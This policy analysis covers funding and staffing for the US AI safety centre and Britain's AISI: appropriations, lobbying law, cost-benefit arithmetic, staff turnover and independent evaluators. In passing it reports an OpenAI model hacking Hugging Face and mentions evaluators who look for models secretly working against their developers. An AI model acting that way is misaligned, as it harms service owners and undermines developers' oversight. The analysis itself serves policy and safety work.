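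Congress can ignore the administration's budget request. For fiscal 2026, it refused a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. The House and Senate appropriations committees write 12 spending bills a year, and NIST's money is in the one for commerce, justice and science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A subcommittee drafts the bill, and the full committee debates and amends it at a meeting called a markup. Each chamber then votes, negotiators settle the differences, and the President signs the result.

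The bill normally gives NIST's research account one large sum. The centre's share appears in "report language", the written instructions that go with the bill. Advocates for the centre are therefore trying to get a sentence into those instructions, and its wording can matter as much as the amount. Changing "up to" to "no less than" in the fiscal 2026 instructions quoted by Federal Budget IQ would have guaranteed the centre its $10 million without increasing the bill's total.

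The committees that write authorisations are separate from the appropriations committees. An authorisation provides no money, but it gives the centre's supporters an official figure to cite. It can also limit the centre's funding, because House rules let a member object to spending above the authorised amount, although the House often waives the rule.

### What US charity law lets a donor fund

Asking Congress for an appropriation counts as lobbying, and US tax law limits how much lobbying tax-deductible money can pay for. A public charity can choose a rule that lets it spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 on lobbying. At most a quarter of a charity's lobbying limit can go toward urging the public to contact legislators.

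Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have less freedom. They pay a tax on anything they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. But a foundation can give an unrestricted grant to a charity that lobbies, or pay the non-lobbying costs of a project that includes some lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000.

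Social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, can lobby for their cause without a spending limit, but their donors get no charitable deduction. For someone in the top federal income tax bracket who can use the whole deduction, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $650,000 after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million.

The law doesn't treat nonpartisan research as lobbying. A foundation can pay for a study that reaches a conclusion about a bill if the study sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and doesn't tell them to contact their legislators. A foundation could therefore fund an estimate of how many testers the centre needs, and Congress wants such an estimate.

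### The campaign for the centre's budget

On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST and the centre than in fiscal 2026. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University, a software trade association and Workday, which sells business software. A coalition this broad is harder to dismiss as a single interest group. But the letter named no sum, so its signatories could claim almost any increase as a success.

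The letter is unlikely to have led to the $28.0 million request. The letter went to Congress, and the administration would normally have begun work on its fiscal 2027 budget the year before.

The broader half of the coalition's request failed in the House. Three weeks after the letter, the appropriations committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's Democrats, the bill cut NIST's research programmes by $119 million to $725 million, not counting projects that individual members had picked. The administration had asked for nearly the same cut, to $729.2 million, even though it wanted the centre to grow. If the centre received $28.0 million of the House total, the rest of NIST's laboratory programmes would lose about $135 million,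 or 16% of their funding.

In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on specially hired experts, for much the same reason.

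Obernolte had support. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, told the meeting that he favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said that she would have backed the $100 million, FedScoop reports. But the committee had no estimate of what the centre's work would cost. The most promising advocacy grant available looks like a study that lists the tests the centre should run and the staff and computing each would need. It might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and a private foundation could lawfully pay for it.

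The withdrawal cost the centre no money. The $20 million left in the bill may be more of a problem, because it is $8 million less than the administration requested. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 unchanged, anyone who wanted to refuse the full $28.0 million could cite the lower figure suggested in the law.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has not yet decided on any of this money. By 30 November, the House had passed only three of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft of the bill that covers NIST (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The text is marked as a draft in preparation for markup (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

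| Proposal | Money for the centre | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $28.0m in fiscal 2027 | No fiscal 2027 spending bill is law |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Last reported step is the committee vote in June |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | Withdrawn in June |
| Obernolte's wider AI bill | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | House Republicans hope to pass it by 3 January |

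Agencies are currently funded by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at roughly last year's level and expires on 11 December. If Congress doesn't replace it, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Another stopgap is much more likely than a full set of spending bills. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expects a stopgap that lasts until February or March.

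The White House has suggested a stopgap to 31 March, with exceptions for programmes that can't manage on last year's money. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists NASA's Moon programme, military health, missile defence and warships as examples, but not the centre. The stopgap would therefore probably keep the centre at about $10 million for half the fiscal year. NIST's research money normally stays available until NIST spends it, so a late increase would delay hiring but need not go to waste.

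The authorising bills have less time, because any bill not enacted by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. House Republicans hope to pass the wider AI bill before then, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of such a bill in June (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026), but their partnership may be ending. Trahan is reworking another AI bill they wrote together, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

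Democrats won both chambers in November, so different people will control the money from January. Rosa DeLauro, one of the four people the coalition wrote to in April, is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that she wants a stopgap only until February. A spending bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican President's signature, but the centre has support in both parties. It therefore has a fair chance of a larger budget in the spring, whether or not advocates push for one.

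### Who asked for AISI's extra money?

techUK did, in its submission to the Treasury in September 2026, the month before the Budget.

There is no good evidence that the submission made a difference. The government had moved AISI to the Cabinet Office two months earlier, so ministers were already paying attention to it. AISI had also just gone without Anthropic's newest model, which gave them a further reason to act. techUK made other requests too, and an organisation that asks for many things is likely to get some of them even if its submission has no influence. The government put more money into a scheme to buy research from British companies, but it declined to create an investment credit for open-source AI or to help small firms pay for adopting AI.

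The influence of advocacy is especially hard to trace in British budgets. The Treasury settles spending with ministers in private, and Parliament almost never changes the figures, so there is no markup where outsiders could see a figure change. An earlier draft of the Budget with less money for AISI would be good evidence of influence, particularly if officials had cited a submission when they raised the figure.

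Advocacy can still be worthwhile because it costs so little. If a £20,000 submission made a £120 million award just 0.1 percentage points more likely, it would be worth £120,000 on average, six times its cost. British charities can also do this work if the spending they ask for would further their charitable purpose and they don't support a political party. But a £1 million campaign wouldn't necessarily achieve 50 times as much as a £20,000 submission.

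### The break-even sum

Suppose a donor can either spend $1 million on staff for the centre or give it to a campaign for the $17 million increase. If the increase lasts one year, and a public dollar does as much good as a private one, the campaign breaks even when

increase in the chance of success × $17 million = $1 million.

An advocacy campaign would have to raise the chance of success by 5.9 percentage points to be as good as the staff grant. A campaign that raised it from 50% to 56% would be slightly better than the grant, and one that raised it from 50% to 53% would be about half as good. This calculation treats taxpayers' money as free to the donor.

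Three of these assumptions are doubtful. The increase might last longer than a year, because each year's budget tends to start from the previous year's. Crowding out might make the staff grant worth less. A public dollar might also do less good than a donor's dollar, because the centre has to spend it under federal pay limits and hiring rules.

The increase could also take money from other useful work. The House bill cuts the budget for NIST's laboratories, so a larger share for the centre would leave less for work such as cybersecurity standards. If half of the extra $17 million came from work that was just as valuable, the net gain would be $8.5 million.

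| Assumptions | Break-even increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| One year, all dollars equal | 5.9 points |
| Increase lasts three years | 2.0 points |
| Government offsets half of a staff grant | 2.9 points |
| Congress provides $20m in total, a $9m increase | 11.1 points |
| Half the increase comes from equally useful NIST work | 11.8 points |
| A public dollar does half as much good as a private one | 11.8 points |
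| Half from useful work, and public dollars half as good | 23.5 points |
| The same, but the increase lasts three years | 7.8 points |

The value of advocacy depends heavily on how long the extra funding lasts, which is easy to overstate. If Congress would have raised the centre's budget a year later anyway, a donor should credit the campaign with only one year of extra funding, even if the centre keeps the higher budget for a decade.

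Tax deductions can also favor paying for staff. A $1 million gift to a charity that pays for staff can cost the donor $650,000 after tax, but gifts to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying are not deductible, so the same $650,000 pays for only $650,000 of lobbying. To match the staff grant at the same cost to the donor, each $1 million of lobbying must raise the chance of success by nine percentage points instead of six.

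The centre might struggle to use $17 million in the first year. At $250,000 per technical employee, that would pay for 68 more people, but AISI added about 35 technical staff a year during its rapid growth. The centre could spend some of the rest on computing or outside research, or keep it for later.

The value of a campaign also depends on the starting odds, and is highest when the decision is close. If the increase already had a 95% chance of passing, a campaign could add at most five points, which wouldn't be enough to break even over a single year. If the chance were 5%, there would be plenty of room to raise it, but it would probably be that low for reasons that $1 million can't overcome.

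### Can lobbying move the odds that far?

Estimates of the return on corporate lobbying may overstate what the lobbying achieved. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 tax break on profits that American multinationals brought home, and estimated that companies gained more than $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for it. But the companies with the most profit abroad had the most reason to lobby, and they would have received the tax break even if only their competitors had lobbied. The estimate also attributes the whole benefit to lobbying, which is right only if Congress would not have passed the law without it.

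Most research on the subject has a selection problem. Organisations lobby when they have a lot to gain and expect to win, so their success partly reflects their choice of campaigns.

John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) tried to correct for it in a study of universities that lobbied for earmarks, the sums that members of Congress direct to particular institutions. When a university's own representative or senator sat on an appropriations committee, it gained roughly $11 to $36 for each dollar it spent on lobbying. For other universities, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The centre has an advantage here because Chris Van Hollen, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, represents Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. But funding 20 more AI testers would win a member fewer votes at home than funding a new university building, because few voters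 would notice the testers.

Karam Kang (2016) came closer to measuring what the break-even calculation requires, by estimating how much lobbying changed the probability that energy policies became law in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. The effect was very small, but the average return was over 130%, because energy policies can be worth so much to the companies affected. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $2 billion subsidy is worth $2 million, while the same change in the chance of the centre's increase would be worth $17,000.

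Money may matter less than these estimates suggest. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found little connection between an interest group's resources and whether it got the policy it wanted. Most often, the existing policy survived. For the centre, that would mean repeated stopgap funding at $10 million.

None of these studies looked at charities that lobby for a small testing body, and the centre may be easier to lobby for than most causes. Its funding increase is tiny by federal standards, and the House committee's vote suggests little organised opposition. Incidents may also do much to persuade lawmakers without any donor's money. At the July hearing, Obernolte used OpenAI's disclosure that its model had hacked Hugging Face to argue that the centre's work was urgent.

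A six-point improvement looks optimistic for a campaign that repeats a request the White House has already made. Two points is more plausible, and would be enough if the increase lasted three years and displaced little else of value. The first $100,000 of advocacy will probably do more than the last, especially if it pays for the missing cost estimate.

### The case for paying people directly

A staff grant is quicker than advocacy. An expert on loan could start once the centre and the lender had signed an agreement, which might take a few months. With advocacy, Congress first has to approve the $28.0 million, and then the centre has to advertise jobs and select and vet candidates. If the spending bill passes in March 2027, many of the people it pays for won't start until late in the year. That delay matters because companies release major new models every few weeks.

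Paying for staff is also much more certain. $1 million pays for three experts on loan for a year, if the centre accepts them. A campaign that raises the chance of success by six percentage points makes no difference to the outcome 94% of the time. A large foundation can accept those odds because it makes many such grants, but a donor with a single $1 million may reasonably not want to.

Paying for staff also lets the donor help choose who does the work. A bigger budget pays for posts, which go to whoever applies and accepts a federal salary. With a grant, a university can lend the centre a specific biologist who earns more than the federal pay cap. If nobody at the centre can design a good test for biological weapons, she might be worth several ordinary recruits. If she and two similar colleagues did twice as much good per dollar as the centre's other spending, the campaign's one-year break-even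 would double to 11.8 points.

The advantage of a staff loan ends when the grant runs out. The donor has to pay again for each further year, while Congress may renew a larger budget with little debate. A loan is more useful if the expert arrives before a budget increase, because she can help to interview and train the recruits it pays for, which would let the centre use the money sooner. If Congress leaves the budget at $10 million, the centre will probably lose her when the loan ends.

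## Is the money lost when staff leave for AI companies?

Most of the money is not lost. When a tester leaves, her salary stops and the institute can spend it on someone else. The institute loses roughly the half-year of pay it spent finding and training her, plus any knowledge that nobody had written down. On that basis, doubling the rate at which staff leave makes each useful year of work only about an eighth more expensive. Turnover is a bigger problem for growth than for cost, because an institute that has to replace 40% of its staff every year may never fill the posts that a larger budget allows. It is less clear whether testers go easy on companies they hope to join, and studies of other public bodies have found mixed results.

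### Who has left, and where did they go?

No turnover rate seems to be public for AISI, the US centre or the EU's AI Office. The closest official figures cover the whole of DSIT, AISI's department until July 2026. About 100 people joined DSIT's payroll in 2023/24 and about 30 left, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In another, undated answer on Parallel Parliament, DSIT said 148 people had left since its records began. Neither answer counts AISI's staff separately or gives the headcount needed to work out a rate. The only source for the US centre is the Associated Press report on ABC News, which mentions departures but not how many.

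The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mostly about senior people. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, stepped down in February 2025 after a year. The centre reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic while she was director. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving after about two years to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would start a non-profit for alignment research and stay on as an adviser to the institute.

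Two other early leaders took public or academic posts. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found AISI, left government in August 2024 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). He then became a visiting fellow at Oxford and a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott, AISI's first director, was promoted within DSIT and replaced by an official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

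Only one of these four went to a developer. But four well-known people are a poor guide to where members of a technical staff of more than 100 go when they leave, since a young engineer who leaves AISI for OpenAI is unlikely to make the news.

DSIT publishes its decisions on the jobs that officials take after leaving, but only for the senior civil service and its equivalents, which probably excludes most of AISI's researchers. It listed two leavers between July 2023 and September 2024 and six in 2025, two of whom joined Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, started there 18 days after leaving, and James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, started the day after he left. Neither entry mentions AISI. DSIT (2026) listed four more leavers for the first three months of 2026, none of whom went to an AI developer.

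People also move from AI companies to government. Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. The independent evaluators also recruit from the companies. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*.

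### What does a departure cost?

A simple model gives a rough answer. If a constant 20% of staff leave each year, the average stay is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years. If 40% leave, it is two and a half years. Suppose that hiring and training take up six months of each stay, and that a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, the figure used earlier for the US centre. Then

cost per useful staff-year = $250,000 × average stay ÷ (average stay − 0.5).

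The table also shows what happens if a recruit needs a full year to become useful, as might happen in a job that requires high-level security clearance. The last two rows are for fixed terms that everyone completes.

| Pattern of leaving | Average stay | Cost per useful year, six months lost | Cost per useful year, twelve months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 5 years | $278,000 | $313,000 |
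| 40% a year | 2.5 years | $313,000 | $417,000 |
| Two-year term | 2 years | $333,000 | $500,000 |
| Three-year term | 3 years | $300,000 | $375,000 |

If each departure loses six months of work, raising the leaving rate from 20% to 40% adds about $35,000 to the cost of a useful year of work. If the US centre spent its whole $10 million on 40 technical employees, it would get the work of about 36 people at the lower rate and 32 at the higher one. That loss matters for such a small body, but most of the money would still pay for useful work.

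The model overstates the cost of a departure because an empty post costs the institute little while it looks for someone, but understates it because a tester in her fourth year is usually better than one in her first. It also treats everyone as equally easy to replace. If the centre's only expert on biological weapons leaves and her team of five can do nothing useful for six months, the centre loses two and a half staff-years, or $625,000. That is five times the model's figure of $125,000 for an ordinary departure.

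Nobody outside the institutes knows whether 20% or 40% is closer to the true figure. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators from their CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs during booms. Their time in regulation also became shorter over the years, especially for the better educated. Highly educated staff in an AI boom could well leave faster than most civil servants.

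#### Turnover and growth

AISI grew from 14 to about 100 technical staff, a net gain of about 35 a year, and its average headcount was about 57. To grow at that rate, it must have recruited about 46 people a year if 20% of staff left annually, or about 58 if 40% left.

If it keeps recruiting at the same pace, it could grow to about 230 technical staff with 20% leaving a year. With 40% leaving, it would stop growing at about 145, when the 58 people it recruits each year would only replace those who leave. A £100 million budget would pay for 167 technical staff. At the lower leaving rate, it would reach that number in about three and a half years, but at the higher rate it would never do so unless it recruited faster.

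If a donor pays for more posts at an institute with high turnover, many of those posts may stay empty. The same money might do more if it were spent on recruiters or on retaining existing staff.

### Does the knowledge go to waste?

A tester who leaves may take detailed knowledge of how AISI works. Someone who designed its tests for biological risk knows which questions it asks and which weaknesses it does not test for. A developer that hired her could train its next model to do well on those tests without making it safer. DSIT tells leavers not to use privileged information, but it can hardly check whether a researcher uses what she remembers when she designs a new safeguard.

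Another complaint is that taxpayers train staff for some of the best-funded companies in the world. On the model's assumptions, that subsidy is about $125,000 per person, which is small compared with what a developer pays a senior researcher. AISI also hires people whom the companies trained at their own expense, such as Irving, who brought years of experience from Google DeepMind.

Staff who leave for AI companies may still create value because developers make most of the decisions that determine whether a model is safe. A former government tester working for a developer can fix a weakness before release and knows whom to call in government when something goes wrong. Research on finance provides some support for this. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that measures of financial firms' risk fell after the firms hired former regulators.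 However, some of those firms may have hired a regulator because they had already decided to take fewer risks.

How much a former tester adds depends on what she does at the company and whom it would have hired instead. Kelly's job title suggests work on useful applications of AI rather than on testing. Irving, who has worked both in government and at AI companies, writes that safety teams at AI companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. If he is right, an additional researcher adds less there than at AISI or a non-profit. Developers can also learn from AISI's published research and test results without hiring anyone.

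It doesn't take much for a departure to break even, though. If a tester leaves after two and a half years and the institute replaces her, it loses half a useful staff-year. Over her next two and a half years, she would have to do a fifth as much good per year as she did at the institute, beyond what the company's second choice would have done. That seems likely for someone who joins a developer's safety team and unlikely for someone who joins its sales team. (The calculation ignores whatever useful work her replacement gave up to take the job.)

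The option of leaving also helps with recruitment. Irving would not have been available to an institute that wanted a commitment for life, and the prospect of a better job later makes AISI's lower pay easier to accept.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The most serious worry is about staff who haven't left yet. Even if nobody has offered her anything, a tester who hopes to work at OpenAI next year might end a test attack on its model a day early, or describe a serious weakness as a moderate one.

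But ambition could also make her tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested both possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the SEC pushed in each case by the share of investors' losses it recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant.

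Enforcement was tougher, on average, when the SEC's lawyers went on to join law firms that defend clients against the SEC. This fits the idea that lawyers advertise their skill by winning. But DeHaan and colleagues found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

The study can't fully establish whether the lawyers fought harder because they wanted private jobs or whether law firms hired the best lawyers, who would have fought hard anyway. The second explanation is less comforting for a public body, because it would mean the SEC was losing its best people.

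The comparison with AI testing is also imperfect. The SEC lawyers went to law firms, not to the companies they had pursued, and law firms earn more when the SEC is a formidable opponent. A tester who joins OpenAI would work for the company whose model she had judged.

Patent examiners are closer to that position, and the evidence about them is less encouraging. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents they granted as a result were of lower quality.

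Which pattern AI testers follow probably depends on the task. Red-teamers show their talent by breaking a model's safeguards, and developers want to hire people who can do that, so doing the job well also helps their careers, as it did for most of the SEC lawyers. Writing the final assessment is more like examining a patent. Deciding how alarming a result is takes judgement, the company would prefer a mild answer, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the answer was too mild. An institute should worry more about the career plans of the people who write and approve its conclusions than about those of the people who attack the models.

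AISI could study this itself if it recorded who worked on each test and where they went next. With about 100 technical staff and a little over 30 models, AISI would need years to detect a small or moderate effect, but the records would cost almost nothing to keep.

### What would it cost to keep people, or to lose them safely?

#### Cooling-off periods

Britain's rules on jobs after government mostly restrict lobbying rather than employment. None of the ten leavers DSIT listed for January 2025 to March 2026 had to wait before starting a new job. McGregor could not deal with the British government for three months, or lobby it for a year on policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic. DSIT still allowed her to work on the company's existing agreement with the government. It listed no lobbying ban for Lowe.

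Official approval may not settle whether someone can hold a public role while working for an AI company. Matt Clifford, who joined AISI's advisory board in 2023, became Anthropic's head of international affairs in September 2026 while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A government department had approved safeguards for the overlap, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned from ARIA within days, after the chair of a parliamentary committee raised a conflict of interest.

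US law permanently bars former federal employees from lobbying the government on specific cases they worked on, which would probably include tests of a particular company's model. A wider one-year ban on lobbying their old agency applies only to senior staff, whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,220 in 2026. A scientist paid the ordinary cap of $197,200 falls just below that threshold. Neither rule stops former employees from taking a job at a company whose model they tested. A separate law bars current employees from working on tests of any developer with which they are negotiating for a job, but it doesn't cover developers they only hope to hear from.

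A stricter rule could make testers wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested. If AISI paid them during that year, as some banks do, each would cost about £167,000 at the top of AISI's pay scale. If AISI had 100 technical staff, 20% left each year and half of those joined developers, the total would be £1.7 million a year, or about 3% of its planned budget.

An unpaid wait would cost AISI nothing directly but would make recruitment harder. A researcher who left AISI after two and a half years and gave up a year's pay at £180,000, near the bottom of the companies' range, would lose the equivalent of £72,000 for each year she had served. She could earn some of that back at a university or an evaluator while she waited. Still, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that some US officials gave up pay to protect their prospects outside government,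 keeping their salaries just below the level that triggers the one-year ban.

#### Retention pay

US agencies can pay an employee up to 25% on top of her basic pay if she would otherwise be likely to leave. A scientist on $197,200 could receive up to $49,300 more and still be under the $253,100 limit on most federal employees' overall pay.

Giving everyone the full amount would rarely be worth it. In the model with six months lost, it would pay for itself only if it cut the leaving rate from 40% to about 8%. A smaller payment of $31,000 would break even if it halved the rate to 20%. The money is best spent on the few people whose departure would stop a whole line of work, since $49,300 is small compared with a $625,000 loss. The drawback is that staff soon learn to get a raise by finding another job offer.

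#### Planned tours of duty

An institute can instead plan for departures by hiring people for fixed terms, like the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios proposed to Congress. A three-year tour costs about $300,000 per useful year, slightly less than an open-ended job when 40% of staff leave each year. A two-year tour costs more per useful year because the same six months of hiring and training take up a larger share of it.

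A known end date lets the institute recruit a successor early. Having both people in the job for a month would cost about $21,000, a small price for passing on unwritten knowledge. But someone whose contract ends in June will be looking for work by January. During those months, the institute would have to keep her from making final judgements on models from companies likely to hire her, which is easier in a team of 20 than in a team of three.

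#### Written methods

Better documentation reduces the cost of each departure, and AISI's testing software, Inspect, already helps with this. Suppose documentation cut the time lost to hiring and training from six months to four, but took up 5% of everyone's working time. If 40% of staff left each year, the cost of a year of useful work would fall from $313,000 to $304,000. If 20% left, it would rise slightly, from $278,000 to $282,000, and the documentation would be worthwhile only if it also kept a specialist's tests running after she left.

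## Can independent evaluators replace government staff?

Independent evaluators can replace many of the government staff who design and run tests, but not the officials who decide how much risk is acceptable and make companies act. A government that buys testing also still needs a few experts of its own to check the work. The evaluators' main weakness is that the companies they test usually choose them and set the terms. Money is less of a problem than it used to be, at least for METR, which raised more in six months of 2026 than six times the US centre's annual budget.

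### Who the evaluators are

METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Donors gave it $13.6 million in 2024 and promised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but it uses the companies' models free of charge. Governments already pay for some of its work. AISI is a donor, and the EU's AI Office has contracted METR to provide technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

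Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a for-profit security company that tests how well models can hack. In 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers.

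The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works on standards for AI audits and argues for making them routine, but doesn't conduct audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Unlike METR, it accepts donations from employees of AI companies, though not from executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Lawfare in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) that he wants auditors to examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. Few people have both the technical and the auditing skills for this, so Brundage proposes mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities.

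Independent evaluators recruit from the same small pool as AI companies and government. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with the AI companies for staff. METR can also outbid AISI, so a large grant to METR could draw testers out of government.

### Which tasks can a government buy in?

Oversight involves at least six tasks, and outsiders are much better suited to some than to others.

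| Task | Can outsiders do it? | What government still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Yes | Someone who can tell a good test from a bad one |
| Running tests | Yes | Spot checks |
| Using classified threat information | Only with security clearance | The information and a secure place to use it |
| Setting risk thresholds | They can advise | A decision by someone accountable to the public |
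| Compelling disclosure | No | Legal power |
| Acting on results | They can publish | Legal power, or influence over the company |

Running tests is the easiest task to contract out. *How much technical talent is there?* estimated that 403 consulting firms employ about 1,100 people with strong machine learning research skills, with an 80% confidence interval of about 250 to 3,200. Eight firms took part in a three-day trial on a real safety research task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. Most charged between $45 and $350 an hour, or roughly $80,000 to $630,000 for a year of 1,800 hours.

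Even the good firms wanted a senior researcher from outside to decide what the work should achieve. A government could hire that person from METR or Apollo, but then it would need someone who could judge whether METR or Apollo had chosen the right test. That judgment is hard because the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test setting.

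Government has an advantage when testing requires secret information. A realistic hacking test might need software flaws that nobody has published. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), one evaluator said he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. British and American intelligence agencies already collect them. A private tester could get clearance to use this material, as defence contractors do, but it couldn't publish much of what it found, and METR is useful mostly because it publishes its findings.

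Setting risk thresholds is difficult for a different reason: it requires a political judgment. Suppose a test shows that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%. METR can say how confident it is in those numbers. But if METR also decides whether the public should accept the increase in return for the model's benefits, voters who disagree can't remove its board.

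Only governments can compel AI companies to act. EU authorities, for example, can order a company to withdraw a model, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Britain's AISI has no such power. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness AISI's red team found in GPT-5.5, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. An independent evaluator such as METR would have been in much the same position, so Britain would lose little legal power by using outsiders.

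Evaluators without legal power can sometimes get a company to change by publishing their findings. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR reviewed it and found problems, and Anthropic planned changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took those changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, it thought a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in public, and Anthropic revised its argument, but nobody could require Anthropic to fix the remaining problems.

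### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

American policy in 2026 increasingly relies on outside evaluators. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The policy non-profit Fathom proposed the idea behind SB 813 in June 2025. In Fathom's version, the government licenses private groups to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and each developer picks a licensed group and pays its fees. CNBC reports that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte put a similar verification scheme into their federal FRONTIER Act, with drafting help from Fathom.

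Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by providing for annual audits starting in 2028. When a law requires audits, the company usually hires and pays the auditor, as it does for financial audits.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company is supposed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a friendly consultant for a short review would face no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies, which is known as embedding.

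| Arrangement | Legal force | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State law | Developer, from a licensed list (Fathom's model) | Developer (Fathom's model) |
| California AB 1405 | State law | Whoever orders the audit, with a registry to consult | Whoever orders the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer |
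| White House accord | None | The company | Left open |
| Accenture at Anthropic | None | Anthropic | Anthropic |
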